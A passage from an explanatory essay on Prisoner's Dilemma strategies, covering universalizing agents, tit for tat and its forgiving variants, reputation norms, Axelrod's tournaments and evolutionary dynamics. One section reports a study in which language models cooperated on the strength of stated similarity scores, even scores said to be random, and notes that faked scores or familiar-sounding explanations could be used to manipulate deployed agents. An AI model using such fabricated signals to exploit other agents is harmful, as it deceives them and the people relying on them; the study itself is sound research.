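| Always cooperate | 30 | 29.5 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 11.5 | 9 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 25 | 9 |
| Tit for tat with apology | 30 | 29.05 | 9 |

Mistakes lead the strategies to different results, but they favour the one that is easiest to exploit. If everyone means well, forgiving a defection does no harm later, and the best response is to keep cooperating.

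Adding people who won't comply has the opposite effect. Suppose one partner in ten always defects and the rest follow the agent's strategy without mistakes. Always cooperating then averages 27 points, and the other three strategies each average 27.9. Because grim trigger scores the same as its more forgiving alternatives, the agent needs both additions to settle on tit for tat with apology.

The question then becomes what would happen if most people did the same, with occasional lapses, rather than if everyone did. To answer it, the agent needs to estimate how many people will defect and whether they will respond to punishment. Philosophers disagree about whether a Kantian may adjust a principle to account for wrongdoers in this way, but a universalizing agent in these games cannot otherwise detect that a strategy is exploitable.

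### When like meets like

Universalizing may leave an agent open to exploitation, but Alger and Weibull's 2013 paper shows that whether evolution eliminates it depends on who meets whom. In the paper's model, people choose according to their preferences, which nobody else can observe, and the resulting payoffs determine which preferences spread.

Imagine a few newcomers who play y in a population that plays x. Let σ (sigma) be the chance that a newcomer meets another newcomer. Its average payoff is

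(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y),

which is the universalizing agent's utility with σ in place of κ. If the residents' κ equals σ, they have already chosen the strategy that maximises this expression, so a newcomer can at best do as well as they do. If the residents behave differently, some newcomer can do better and spread.

With random matching, a rare newcomer almost never meets another, so σ is 0 and selfishness is stable. In a population that always cooperates, a rare defector would earn 5 points while the residents earned 3. But if newcomers met each other three quarters of the time, a defector would average only 2 points.

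Alger and Weibull calculate σ for several kinds of relationship. Between siblings who each take their values from one parent at random, it is 1/2. With the payoffs used here, agents with a κ of 1/2 would cooperate two thirds of the time. For business graduates, they imagine classes of 100 in which a new course changes the values of 40 students, and half of all graduates form partnerships with classmates. That gives a σ of about 0.2, so the stable type would be slightly moral but would still always defect in this Prisoner's Dilemma, as a selfish person does.

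*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the main theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that the result fails if players can settle on equilibria in which they randomise or act differently from each other. If any preference is stable when players randomise, it leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The case for partial morality is therefore stronger than the case for universalizing in particular.

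In either version, the matching process protects the agent, who does nothing to identify or resist an exploiter. Alger and Weibull assume that people can't choose their partners or imitate another type. An exploiter who could seek out universalizing agents would escape the disadvantage of meeting other exploiters. Their model also predicts that if people can see which group others belong to, they will be moral within their own group and selfish outside it. An outsider would then have good reason to pretend to be a member.

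### Cooperation based on signals of similarity

AI agents often run on the same model, so they may have good reason to expect others to decide as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar each was to its partner, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and had each model play ten separate one-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma at each level of similarity.

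Without mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was mentioned, six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero as similarity approached 100%.

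The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the partner's welfare. It mostly justified cooperation as self-interested, since a similar partner would probably make the same choice. This is evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about others' choices. The argument fails under causal decision theory, which GPT-5.4 mini tended to follow, because cooperating doesn't cause the partner to cooperate.

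Kundu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning with a new kind of equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching strategy if a partner would make the same switch with probability b. For two players, this is mathematically equivalent to an equilibrium between universalizing agents with κ = b. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b is above 1/2. With the payoffs used here, b would have to be at least 2/3, because players can randomise.

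However, the weight κ expresses a moral commitment, which a partner's defection does not refute, while the probability b is a belief about the partner and can be false. An agent that believes its partner will match its choice with probability 0.8 and otherwise defect expects 2.4 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If the partner has faked the score and defects, the agent gets 0 and the partner gets 5.

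Some of the models would be easy to fool in this way. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma 4 mostly recognised such scores as meaningless, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the stated similarity was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. The experiment did not include an adversary trying to profit from a false score, but Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use fabricated signals to manipulate deployed agents.

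Similarity scores can mislead even when they are genuinely measured. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from the models' answers to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. When the models judged the similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and cooperated more. They gave lower scores when they saw only the answers. An exploiter might therefore win an agent's trust by explaining its answers in a familiar way, whatever it intended to do in the game.

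Repeated play gives the agent better evidence. If it cooperates and its partner defects, they have made different choices, and the agent can lower its estimate of b. After a few such rounds it would stop cooperating, so an exploiter would gain from a fake score for only a few rounds. An agent that universalizes each move with κ = 1 would learn just as much about its partner but would keep cooperating.

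## Rules that cooperate only with cooperators

A fully universalizing agent that judges one move at a time treats a loyal partner and a habitual defector alike. Reciprocal rules make the agent's next move depend on what its partner has done. The simplest, tit for tat, loses only about one point a match to a partner who always defects. Most of its problems come from defections that aren't exploitation, such as slips, misread moves and deserved punishments.

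### Forbidding and requiring

The conditional-cooperation norm forbids only defecting against someone who has just cooperated. A separate norm, "answer defection with defection", covers partners who have just defected.

| Norm | If the partner has just cooperated | If the partner has just defected |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not defect against a cooperator" | must cooperate | may do either |
| "Answer defection with defection" | may do either | must defect |
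| Both norms together | must cooperate | must defect |
| "Always cooperate" | must cooperate | must cooperate |

An unconditional cooperator and a tit for tat player both obey the first norm, but against a constant defector at δ = 0.9, the unconditional cooperator earns 0 and the tit for tat player earns 9. Knowing that an agent follows the norm therefore tells us very little about how easily others can exploit that agent. The norm doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two players who both open with a defection can keep defecting forever without breaking it, because neither has ever cooperated. The second norm is just as incomplete, since a player who always defects never violates it.

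Tit for tat follows both norms and cooperates in the first round, when neither applies. If an agent follows only the first norm, something else has to determine how it treats defectors, such as self-interest, another principle or a habit from training. This is true of the "deontological" learning agent of Tennant and colleagues, which gets the same moral reward whether it cooperates or defects after its opponent defects.

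### Tit for tat against a selfish partner

Tit for tat responds only to the partner's last move, so a partner who wants points has three plans worth comparing.

| Partner's plan | Partner's payoffs | Expected total | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3… | 3/(1 − δ) | 30 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1… | 5 + δ/(1 − δ) | 14 |
| Alternate, starting with a defection | 5, 0, 5, 0… | 5/(1 − δ²) | 26.3 |

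Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2. It is at least as good as alternating if R + δR ≥ T + δS, which means that δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S), or 2/3. The second condition is stricter, so a selfish partner does best to cooperate with tit for tat when δ ≥ 2/3. In short relationships, the main concern is a partner who alternates by defecting, making amends and defecting again. At δ = 0.6, alternating earns 7.8 points, cooperating 7.5 and always defecting 6.5.

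Permanent retaliation, or grim trigger, needs a δ of only 1/2, because an offender can't buy its way back with one round of cooperation.

When a tit for tat player meets a constant defector, it earns 9 points and the defector earns 14. It earns one point less than it would by defecting from the start, because it cooperates in the first round. It does the same with every stranger, so a defector who keeps moving on to new partners can collect 5 points from each.

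A selfish player may do better by not carrying out its threat to retaliate. Suppose a tit for tat player suffers a defection from another tit for tat player. If it retaliates, the two will take turns defecting, and it will earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it forgives, both will cooperate, and it will earn 3 a round. These are the same two streams of payoffs as before, so when δ is above 2/3, the threat deters a selfish partner, but a selfish victim would earn more by forgiving. This is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, tit for tat is generally not subgame perfect. An agent that retaliates on principle would carry out the threat anyway, though it would earn less than if it forgave.

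### What one mistake does

Two tit for tat players who never err never defect against each other, so the flaw shows only after a mistake. In the table, two players follow the same strategy, and the first defects by accident in round 1 (C is cooperation, D is defection, and the first player's move is listed first).

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
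| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | D, C |
| Grim trigger | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Contrite tit for tat | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | C, C |

The tit for tat players fall into a feud in which each defection answers the last. While it goes on, each averages 2.5 points a round. Only another slip can end it, and the result depends on whose move goes wrong. If the player who was about to retaliate cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes. If the player who was about to cooperate defects instead, both go on defecting, until a further slip starts the alternation again. In a very long match, two such players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual defection, so each averages

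½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

Two players who tossed coins would get the same average. Rarer slips make each phase longer but don't change the share of time spent in each, so the average doesn't rise back towards 3 as the error rate falls. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen tit for tat's performance.

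This result holds only in long matches. At δ = 0.9, with a 1% chance of error on each move, most matches end before the first error, and two tit for tat players can still expect about 29.0 points each. In a long match, grim trigger does far worse than tit for tat. Cooperation returns only if both players make an error in the same round, so the average score per round falls close to 1.

Real people have the same trouble with strict reciprocity. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that unintended errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed tit for tat, and they proposed generosity as the remedy.

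### How much forgiveness is safe

A generous tit for tat player always returns cooperation and forgives each defection with some probability q. If two such players each forgive a third of defections, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but it would also weaken the penalty for defecting. Molander worked out how much a player can forgive before a selfish partner gains by defecting. The limit follows from two comparisons in a very long match.

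The first concerns a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. The defection gains T − R. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the partner then gets S instead of R. The defection doesn't pay if

(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The second concerns a partner who never stops defecting. Such a partner gets T in the rounds when the player forgives and P in the others. This is no better than mutual cooperation if

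qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The largest safe value of q is therefore

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the payoffs used here, the two limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so a player can safely forgive a third of defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes this formula but mistakenly gives the answer as 25%. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) and *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grim, 1996) both call the strategy of forgiving one defection in three "generous tit for tat".

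If the match can end before the partner faces retaliation, the first limit falls to 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). This is about 26% at δ = 0.9. It is zero at δ = 2/3 because even strict tit for tat only just deters a selfish partner at that value.

"Safe" here means that a partner can't profit by exploiting the player, though a partner who does so anyway can still hurt the player's score. In a long match against a player who forgives a third of defections, a constant defector averages 2.33 points a round and leaves the player with 0.67, a third of a point below its security level. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3 points a round, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, while the player averages only 2.17. A designer who expected some partners to be spiteful would want the player to forgive less than a third of defections.

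Generosity also works only when mistakes are fairly uncommon. If nearly half of all moves went wrong, a partner's defection would be almost no evidence of its intentions, and its future moves would hardly depend on how others treated it, so the best reply would be to defect.

People who play with moderate noise seem to discover something similar for themselves. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had subjects play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the computer sometimes changed their intended moves. Where the payoffs allowed cooperation in equilibrium, cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones, and the successful strategies did not punish a first defection. This leniency is closer to tit for two tats than to random forgiveness. A partner can exploit predictable leniency by defecting as often as it allows, but the subjects used such varied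 strategies that few could have known which partners were lenient.

### Contrition and good standing

Under contrition, the player who makes a mistake bears the loss from it, whereas under generosity the victim does. The economist Robert Sugden proposed contrition in 1986. It depends on a record of whether each player's standing is good or bad.

Both players begin in good standing. A player who cooperates is always in good standing afterwards. Defecting puts a player in bad standing unless the defection was provoked, meaning that the player was in good standing at the time and the partner was not. Contrite tit for tat cooperates unless it is provoked.

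| | First player's move | First player's standing afterwards | Second player's move | Second player's standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | defects by mistake | bad | cooperates | good |
| Round 2 | cooperates | good | defects, with provocation | good |
| Round 3 | cooperates | good | cooperates | good |

An ordinary tit for tat player would make the same moves in round 2, but not in round 3. The first player has just suffered a defection, but does not retaliate because the defection was deserved. Each player has received 5 points once and 0 once, and the defections stop. This rule is the "tit for tat with apology" that did best in the previous section once the imagined world included mistakes.

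An exploiter gains nothing extra when the other player is contrite. A constant defector never regains good standing, so a contrite player defects against it from the second round on, and the totals are again 9 for the contrite player and 14 for the defector. A partner that has defected can regain good standing only by cooperating while its victim defects, and it loses more by doing so than it gained from the original defection.

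Contrite tit for tat also makes the threat of punishment credible. The victim of a defection gets 5 points by punishing a contrite offender and 3 by letting the offence go. At δ = 0.9, an offender can expect 27 points by accepting the punishment at once and 25.3 by holding out for a round first. Both players therefore do better by following the rule, and contrite tit for tat is subgame perfect for any δ of at least 2/3.

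*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) explains that if mistakes are always possible, every sequence of moves will sometimes occur. A strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every sequence. A modified tit for tat meets this condition, but so does unconditional defection. Mistakes can therefore stabilise cooperation without making it more likely to arise.

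Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of remembered moves can replace information about a player's standing. When two players have been taking turns to defect for a long time, only the one who started is in the wrong, and the first offence may be further back than either can remember.

The strategy's main weakness is disagreement about the facts. It easily repairs an accidental defection because both players see it the same way. But if one contrite player misreads its partner's cooperation as a defection, it punishes the partner. The partner sees an unprovoked defection and punishes in turn, which the first player takes as a second offence. From then on they alternate defections as two tit for tat players would, averaging 2.5 points, and each player's record shows the other at fault. Random forgiveness would end this cycle too, because a generous player doesn't need to know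 who is to blame.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 points and otherwise changes it. In effect, it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. This repairs both kinds of error without tracking who was to blame. After a slip, the offender has won 5 points and defects again, while the victim has received 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch and cooperation resumes. Nowak and Sigmund reported the rule's unexpected success in evolutionary simulations in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993).

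Win-stay, lose-shift has little to recommend it as a moral rule. It breaks both of the norms in the first table, since it keeps defecting after a successful defection, even though its partner has just cooperated, and it offers cooperation after mutual defection. If it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting because the partner doesn't retaliate. This exploitation is useful in a population, however. Win-stay, lose-shift players exploit unconditional cooperators as soon as an accidental defection reveals that they won't retaliate, so unconditional cooperation can't spread unnoticed as it can among tit for tat players.

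Win-stay, lose-shift is vulnerable to constant defectors, who earn 5 and 1 in turn against it. With these payoffs, that is worth more than cooperating at every δ below 1. Dal Bó and Pujals (2012) showed in *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* that when players are patient and mistakes are rare, win-stay, lose-shift can repel invasions up to a certain size by any combination of other strategies. Their result requires a temptation payoff smaller than 5, because with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even a single defector among many win-stay, lose-shift players earns more than they do.

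Boerlijst and colleagues describe Prudent Pavlov, a more careful variant of win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) that returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. Against it, a constant defector gets 5 points only every third round, and a selfish partner prefers to cooperate if δ is above about 0.62. The next table compares the strategies at δ = 0.9, with a generous player that forgives a quarter of defections, just inside the safe limit.

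| Strategy | Average total from a mistaken defection on, if both players use it | Own total against a constant defector | The defector's total | Recovers from a misread move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 11.5 | 9 | 14 | no |
| Tit for tat | 25 | 9 | 14 | no |
| Generous tit for tat | 28.5 | 6.8 | 23 | yes |
| Contrite tit for tat | 29.1 | 9 | 14 | no |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 27.7 | 4.7 | 31.1 | yes |
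| Prudent Pavlov | 26.1 | 6.3 | 24.8 | yes |

A selfish partner would earn 30 by cooperating throughout, so constant defection earns more only against win-stay, lose-shift. Contrite tit for tat has the best figures as long as both players agree about what happened. Three strategies can recover from a misunderstanding, but all three also give a constant defector more.

### Reputations among strangers

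All these rules rely on meeting the same partner again. A defector that moves from one stranger to the next can exploit each of them once, unless they know how it treated its earlier partners. When people help those who have helped others, researchers call it indirect reciprocity.

The simplest way to track reputation is image scoring, in which cooperating improves a person's image and defecting damages it. But refusing to help a known cheat also counts as defecting, so it damages the refuser's image. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, object that image scoring never gives people a positive reason to treat partners differently according to their images, because a partner's image has no effect on one's own future. Rules based on standing do give people a reason, since they excuse defections against partners in bad standing. But these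 rules require more information, because to judge whether a defection was justified, an observer has to know the victim's standing, which depends on how the victim treated earlier partners, on those partners' standing, and so on without end.

Clark and colleagues looked for something in between. In their model, a player's record is the number of times the player has defected, with occasional false entries. A record is good while it stays below a fixed limit, and two players cooperate if both have good records. This rule can sustain cooperation, but not with the payoffs used here. If one more entry reduces a player's later payoffs by m points, m must exceed the greed, T − R = 2, to stop the player from defecting against a cooperator. But m must be less than the fear, P − S = 1, to make the same player willing to defect against somebody with a bad record, so no value of m works. A record that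 doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified defections can support cooperation only when fear exceeds greed by enough. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and −4, for example, up to about 71% of a population can cooperate when lifetimes are long and false entries are rare.

### A million moral systems

A rule for strangers therefore has two parts, a way of acting and a way of judging others. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, examined every combination of the two within a simple framework. Members of a large population meet in random pairs. Each has a good or bad reputation and chooses a move based on both players' reputations. An observer then gives both players new reputations, which everybody accepts.

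A strategy specifies a move for each of four combinations of reputations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 strategies. A norm specifies a verdict for each of 16 combinations of reputations and moves, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 norms. Pairing every strategy with every norm gives 1,048,576 moral systems. Peña and colleagues tested whether each one could resist a few newcomers who used any of the other 15 strategies while the norm stayed the same. They did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and Chicken (which they call the snowdrift game), over the whole range of payoffs for which mutual cooperation gives the highest total.

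With error rates of 2%, 1,024 systems clearly stood out from the rest as both cooperative and stable. They all use a discriminating strategy, under which a player with a good reputation cooperates with partners whose reputation is good and defects against those whose reputation is bad. Four strategies fit this description, and they differ in what players do when their own reputation is bad.

| Own reputation, partner's reputation | Good, good | Good, bad | Bad, good | Bad, bad |
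|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Contrite discriminator | cooperate | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Obfuscated discriminator | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Petulant discriminator | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |

The 1,024 systems also share what the study calls a consistent norm. As long as a player's partner is following the strategy, observers, who follow it themselves, give the player a good reputation for doing what it prescribes and a bad one for doing anything else.

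Consistency alone doesn't make a system resistant in every game. The petulant discriminator, whose members restore their reputation by a show of defiance, reminds Peña and colleagues of honour cultures. A constant defector can exploit it in some Prisoner's Dilemmas. The defector's first defection gives it a bad reputation, so its next partner defects against it. But under this norm, defecting while in bad standing restores a good reputation, so the defector can exploit the partner after that. It alternately earns 5 and 1, just as it would against win-stay, lose-shift.

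The plain discriminator fails in some games of Chicken because contrite players can invade. Suppose the payoffs are 6 for defecting on a cooperator, 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for cooperating alone and 0 for mutual defection. Because of errors of judgement, two players with bad reputations occasionally meet. Plain discriminators both defect, regain their good reputations and cooperate with their next partners, each earning 0 + 5 = 5 over two rounds. A contrite newcomer cooperates instead and gets 3. Under the norm, this leaves it with a bad reputation, so its next partner defects and it gets 3 again. Its total of 6 is still higher, so contrition spreads. In a population that is already contrite, the two players both cooperate, regain their good reputations at once and each earn 5 + 5 = 10. A newcomer who defected would get 6 + 3 = 9.

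Peña and colleagues proved that only the contrite discriminator with a consistent norm is stable in every one of these games when players always carry out their intended moves and errors of judgement become vanishingly rare. The proof covers the 114,688 systems in which nearly everyone cooperates and has a good reputation. Of these, 12,800 can keep out constant defectors in every game, 4,608 can also keep out unconditional cooperators, and 256 can keep out rival discriminators as well. These 256 share one strategy and differ only in how they judge someone whose partner has broken the rules.

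The difference between permitting and requiring punishment matters again at the second of these steps. Contrite tit for tat, applied to strangers with Sugden's rules of standing, is one of the "leading eight", the moral systems that earlier researchers had found best for a simple kind of Prisoner's Dilemma. Under Sugden's rules, a player in good standing may punish a partner in bad standing but stays in good standing either way. Permission is enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because punishing a partner who is making amends gives a payoff of 5 and sparing them gives 3. In the Stag Hunt these payoffs are reversed, so unconditional cooperators do better than the residents unless observers condemn them for letting offenders off. Four of the leading eight fail because they approve of such leniency. The version of Sugden's system that requires punishment is the only one of the eight that is stable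 in every game.

Letting unconditional cooperators spread is a mild fault in the Stag Hunt. A population of them would cooperate fully, and a defector among them would get 3 points instead of the 5 it would get by cooperating. Their leniency becomes dangerous if they also play Prisoner's Dilemmas and are just as lenient there. The finding therefore supports compulsory punishment in a society that uses one moral system for everything, but it gives much weaker support for punishment in a setting where nobody can profit by exploiting lenient people.

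Among contrite discriminators, a constant defector gets about 1 point a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because after its first offence later partners know its reputation and defect in return. This protection depends on everyone having the same opinion of each player. Observers in the model may all misjudge a player, but they can't disagree, and disagreement ruins contrite tit for tat between two players. Peña and colleagues call public reputation a substantive assumption and leave private opinions for later work. Their newcomers can also choose only between ways of acting, so they can't spread false reports or introduce a rival standard of judgement, as an exploiter who understood the system might try to do.

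## Testing rules in tournaments and evolving populations

A best reply shows the most that one well-informed opponent could gain against a rule. Most opponents know less, and many aren't trying to exploit anyone. To see how a rule does with varied partners, researchers run tournaments, in which strategies from a fixed set play one another, and evolutionary simulations, in which strategies that earn more become more common.

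### How a tournament works

In a round-robin tournament, every strategy plays a repeated game against every other one, and usually against a copy of itself. The strategy with the highest average score wins. The organiser must first decide which strategies enter, what the payoffs are, how long matches last, how often moves go wrong and how scores determine the winner. Most organisers also limit the information available to the strategies. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies that had no access to the length of a match, the play in other matches or the identity of their opponents.

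Changing only which strategies enter a tournament can reverse their ranking. Suppose three strategies each play the others and a copy of themselves at δ = 0.9, and then a fourth joins.

| Total score | Three entrants | Grim trigger joins | A second unconditional cooperator joins instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 99 | 99 |
| Grim trigger | – | 99 | – |
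| Always defect | 74 | 88 | 124 |

The defector wins the first tournament, comes last in the second and wins the third easily. The unconditional cooperator overtakes the defector in the second tournament because it scores 30 points against grim trigger, while the defector scores only 14.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit computer programs. He added a program that moved at random, and each pair played 200 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated with each other earned 600 points each. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504. The eight "nice" programs, which never defected first, took the top eight places.

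Those eight scored close to 600 against one another, so their order depended on how they did against the other programs. Axelrod called two of these, by Graaskamp and Downing, "kingmakers". Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) published the full table of scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, so readers can work out what would have happened without those two programs.

| Nice program | Average score | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Against the random program | Average without the two kingmakers |
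|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 441 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 573 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 464 | 515 |
| Friedman (grim trigger) | 473 | 307 | 207 | 598 | 507 |

Without the kingmakers, tit for tat would have come last among the eight nice programs, and Nydegger's program would have won. Tit for tat did well against both kingmakers because it could return to cooperation after a defection, while grim trigger got stuck in mutual defection. Against the random program, grim trigger's permanent defection was an advantage, since the random program's moves didn't depend on its opponent's.

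Rapoport and colleagues also tried a format in which the 15 programs were divided into three groups of five and the group winners met in a final. They calculated the result for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%. If the organiser had counted matches won instead of points, tit for tat would have come last, because it can never outscore an opponent. This objection is weaker than the one about format, since a player who wants points has no reason to care who won the match.

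Tit for tat won again in Axelrod's second tournament, which had 63 programs. Their designers had seen an analysis of the first tournament but didn't know how long matches would last. Axelrod drew five match lengths at random, averaging 151 rounds, and used the same five for every pair.

### Reruns and larger fields

The code that ran the second tournament is lost, but the submitted Fortran programs survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won about 31% of the time. Borufsen's program mostly plays like tit for tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and of alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it checks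 whether its opponent seems random or very uncooperative, and if so it starts defecting.

The original field suited tit for tat. Entrants cooperated on 75% of moves on average, and many designers had written their programs to cooperate with tit for tat or something like it. Axelrod had found that scores against five of the programs predicted almost all of the variation in overall scores. In the reconstruction, scores against those five still accounted for 96% of the variation.

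Knight and colleagues then examined how a few more entrants would have changed the outcome. They worked out the result for every way of adding one, two, three or four of 209 newer strategies, nearly 79 million tournaments in total. Tit for tat won 85% of the tournaments with one extra entrant, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. When all 272 strategies played in one tournament, tit for tat finished outside the top 16. Most of the leaders were strategies trained by computer for this game, and they seemed to gain partly by exploiting weaker entrants. Borufsen's program came 16th, the best result for any of the original entries.

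Errors also hurt tit for tat. When each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation among the original 63 programs fell from 75% to 65%, and Borufsen's program, now tenth, finished ahead of tit for tat. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test isn't quite fair to the original designers, many of whom would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned errors.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments so that their results would not depend on one set of competitors. Each tournament had between 3 and 195 randomly chosen strategies, and match length and error rate also varied. No strategy did well in every type of tournament. In an earlier version of the study, *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), tit for tat typically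 finished about a third of the way down the ranking in tournaments with a fixed match length and no errors.

The winners had some traits in common:

- They were nice when matches were long or free of errors.
- They retaliated readily in short matches and were more generous when moves could go wrong.
- They were "a little envious", sometimes continuing to defect against an opponent they had just exploited.
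- They were often complicated, contrary to Axelrod's advice not to be too clever.
- They adapted to the field, and in most types of tournament they cooperated about as often as the average entrant.

The last trait may explain tit for tat's early success. Tit for tat copies its opponents, so it cooperates about as often as they do, while an unconditional cooperator always cooperates more than average.

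The evidence for generosity is less clear than the list suggests. Winning strategies often cooperated about half the time after an opponent had exploited them. But across all entrants, strategies that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to finish lower, even in tournaments with errors. A strategy can forgive moderately and still win, but these results don't show that forgiving more would help a typical strategy.

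### From tournaments to populations

In a tournament, bad strategies influence the result as much as good ones. In an evolutionary simulation, strategies that do badly become rare, and those that scored well by exploiting them may then do badly too.

The simulation starts with a population in which each member has a strategy. Members play each other, and their payoffs determine their fitness, which is the likely number of copies of their strategy in the next generation. Copying can represent having children or imitation. Occasionally a mutation, representing a copying error or a deliberate experiment, replaces a member's strategy with a new one.

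Selection strength determines how much payoffs matter compared with luck. In a common model of imitation, a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random and copies that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other player earned and s is the selection strength. If the gap is 2 points, the player copies the more successful strategy 50.5% of the time when s is 0.01 and 88% of the time when s is 1. Weak selection can therefore let a less successful strategy spread by chance.

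The following totals, at δ = 0.9, are enough to work out a simple case by hand.

| Total for the player on the left | Against always cooperate | Against tit for tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

Suppose that a share x of a large population plays tit for tat, the rest always defect, and everyone meets at random. A tit for tat player averages 30x + 9(1 − x), and a defector averages 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit for tat earns more if

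9 + 21x > 10 + 4x,

which means that x must exceed 1/17, or about 6%. A tit for tat player loses only 1 point by offering cooperation to a defector but gains 16 by finding another tit for tat player, so it doesn't need to find one often.

When tit for tat players make up less than 1/17 of the population, they earn less than defectors. They can still become common if they meet each other more often than they would under random matching, or by luck. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* calculates that a single tit for tat player in a population of 100 defectors has a 1.3% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a strategy with no advantage or disadvantage.

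Hilbe and colleagues describe the other route out of universal defection, which begins when suspicious tit for tat (defect first, then copy the opponent) spreads by chance. A newcomer who cooperates for two rounds before copying its opponent can then get these players to cooperate, earning 27 points from each of them and 8.1 from each constant defector. The newcomer does better than the residents once about a tenth of them are suspicious players.

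### How the kindest members let defectors in

The route back to defection starts when unconditional cooperators, who earn the same 30 points as the tit for tat players around them, become common by chance. If they make up a share y of the residents, a newly arrived defector averages

50y + 14(1 − y) = 14 + 36y.

This is more than 30 if y exceeds 4/9, or about 44%. Each unconditional cooperator who replaces a tit for tat player makes defection more profitable, because only tit for tat players deter it.

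Chance can carry the population past that point. When two strategies earn the same, their shares still rise and fall because some members happen to leave more copies than others, which biologists call neutral drift. Suppose that in a population of 100, one member at a time dies and is replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen member. The descendants of a single unconditional cooperator then have about one chance in 45 of reaching 45 members before they die out. If newcomers keep arriving, the descendants of one will eventually reach that number.

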